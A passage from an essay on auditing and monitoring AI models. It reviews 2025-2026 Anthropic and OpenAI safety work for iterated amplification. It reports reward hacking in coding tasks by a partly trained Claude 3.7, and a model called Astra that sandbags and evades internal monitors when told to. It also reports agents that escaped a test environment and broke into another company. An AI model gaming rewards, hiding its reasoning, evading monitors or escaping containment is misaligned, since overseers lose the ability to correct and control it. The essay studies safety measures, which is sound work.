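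Hubinger thinks the whole approach depends on whether people can understand models well enough. There has to be a safe A0 that performs well, that training can find without too much extra difficulty, and that an overseer can examine and confidently approve. He suggests three ways to achieve this: better inspection tools, training that rewards a model for being easy to understand, and network designs that are easier to understand from the start.

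### What developers checked in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a plan similar to Hubinger's, but doesn't require a trusted inspector at every step. Anthropic would audit a model at several points during fine-tuning, using many methods in parallel. If an audit found warning signs, developers would look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. Tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found signs that the model was exploiting flaws in how its coding tasks were scored. Anthropic then adjusted the fine-tuning, which partly fixed the problem.

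The essay cites a trial audit in which several independent methods revealed facts about a model's alignment that ordinary behavioural tests didn't readily show. One method splits the model's internal activity into interpretable features, and another prompts the model to speak as someone other than the assistant. The essay argues that about six good methods should together catch any potentially catastrophic misalignment in systems around the level of human experts, though it doesn't treat any single method as reliable.

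Armstrong's warning about selecting for models that only look uncorrupted applies to repeated audits, because developers keep retraining until a model passes. If every attempt produced a misaligned model and the audit independently missed one in ten, there would be a 65 percent chance that at least one of ten attempts passed. Anthropic thinks that a strong set of audits might remain reliable over thousands of repetitions, but that a handful could be too many if developers had only two or three methods and some bad luck.

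The essay also reports essentially no natural cases of misalignment that thorough testing clearly couldn't have caught. This is encouraging, but people can report only the cases they eventually noticed, and actual tests are often less thorough than they could be. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed and that staff saw during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access and used those failures to design new tests.

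The results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, are mixed. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra stayed within its limits better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour.

Astra's written reasoning, or chain of thought, had also become less useful to monitors because it was less likely to contain incriminating information and Astra had more control over what it wrote there. When testers told Astra to underperform on an evaluation without being caught, it succeeded. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage testers had requested. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text. It also stressed that most of this evidence comes from tests in which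 people told the model to evade monitoring.

These two findings make the count of flags harder to interpret. If monitors catch 80 percent of bad actions, 100 bad actions produce 80 flags. A drop to 40 flags could mean that the number of bad actions has halved, or that there are still 100 and the monitors now catch only 40 percent of them. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra is better aligned, so the first explanation may well be mostly right, but the count alone isn't enough to tell. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways of auditing alignment that don't rely on the chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that chain-of-thought monitoring probably won't be good enough for its current use in a year.

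Trends in network design may make Hubinger's third approach harder. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, which run information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more reasoning without writing it down. They mainly feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

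Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a new OpenAI system that checks more than a model's written reasoning. Probes first look for patterns in the model's internal activity. Other models then review its reasoning and tool use, and can alert a person. OpenAI tested the system by replaying records of the July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the company Hugging Face. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in.

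That is a real improvement for stopping an agent that breaks out, but it is weaker evidence about whether monitors could find a fault in A0's judgment. An adviser that is slightly too lenient towards one agency doesn't break out, and each of its answers may look reasonable.

### How much confidence the evidence supports

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. This comes close to asking for a check on each model before anyone builds on it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI had already taken a similar step in August, when it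 held back its largest planned run while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller ones.

Some of OpenAI's guidelines address problems that A0 would have too. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise tests, set thresholds that would block further progress, and keep automated graders away from a model's written reasoning. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they wouldn't apply to an A0 that learned purely by imitating H. They would apply to a later model trained on rewards, after the developers had already relied on A0.

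OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) find significant limitations in existing safety cases for alignment, using deceptive alignment as their case study.

Current methods could give developers good evidence that A0 has no common fault that they know how to test for. The methods could also show that A0 behaved well in tests designed to make it misbehave, though it may have recognised that it was being tested. These methods couldn't show that A0 has no rare fault or hidden aim, or that it would judge a more capable successor the way H would.

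Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims that much for its own models in these documents. Anthropic comes closest, hypothesizing that a model that finally passes all its audits is very likely to be aligned. It says it isn't certain of this, limits the claim to early systems around human level, and accepts that the approach largely gives up on highly confident arguments for safety. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI is more cautious about models still in training. It writes that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" at that stage, so it depends heavily on isolating them. It trains frontier models without live internet access, has teams of its strongest models try to break out, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

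Isolation would do much less for iterated amplification. A sealed environment can stop A0 from sending an email or attacking another company's computers, but the developers still have to give A0's answers to H and train A1 on the result, so any bias in those answers leaves the environment too.
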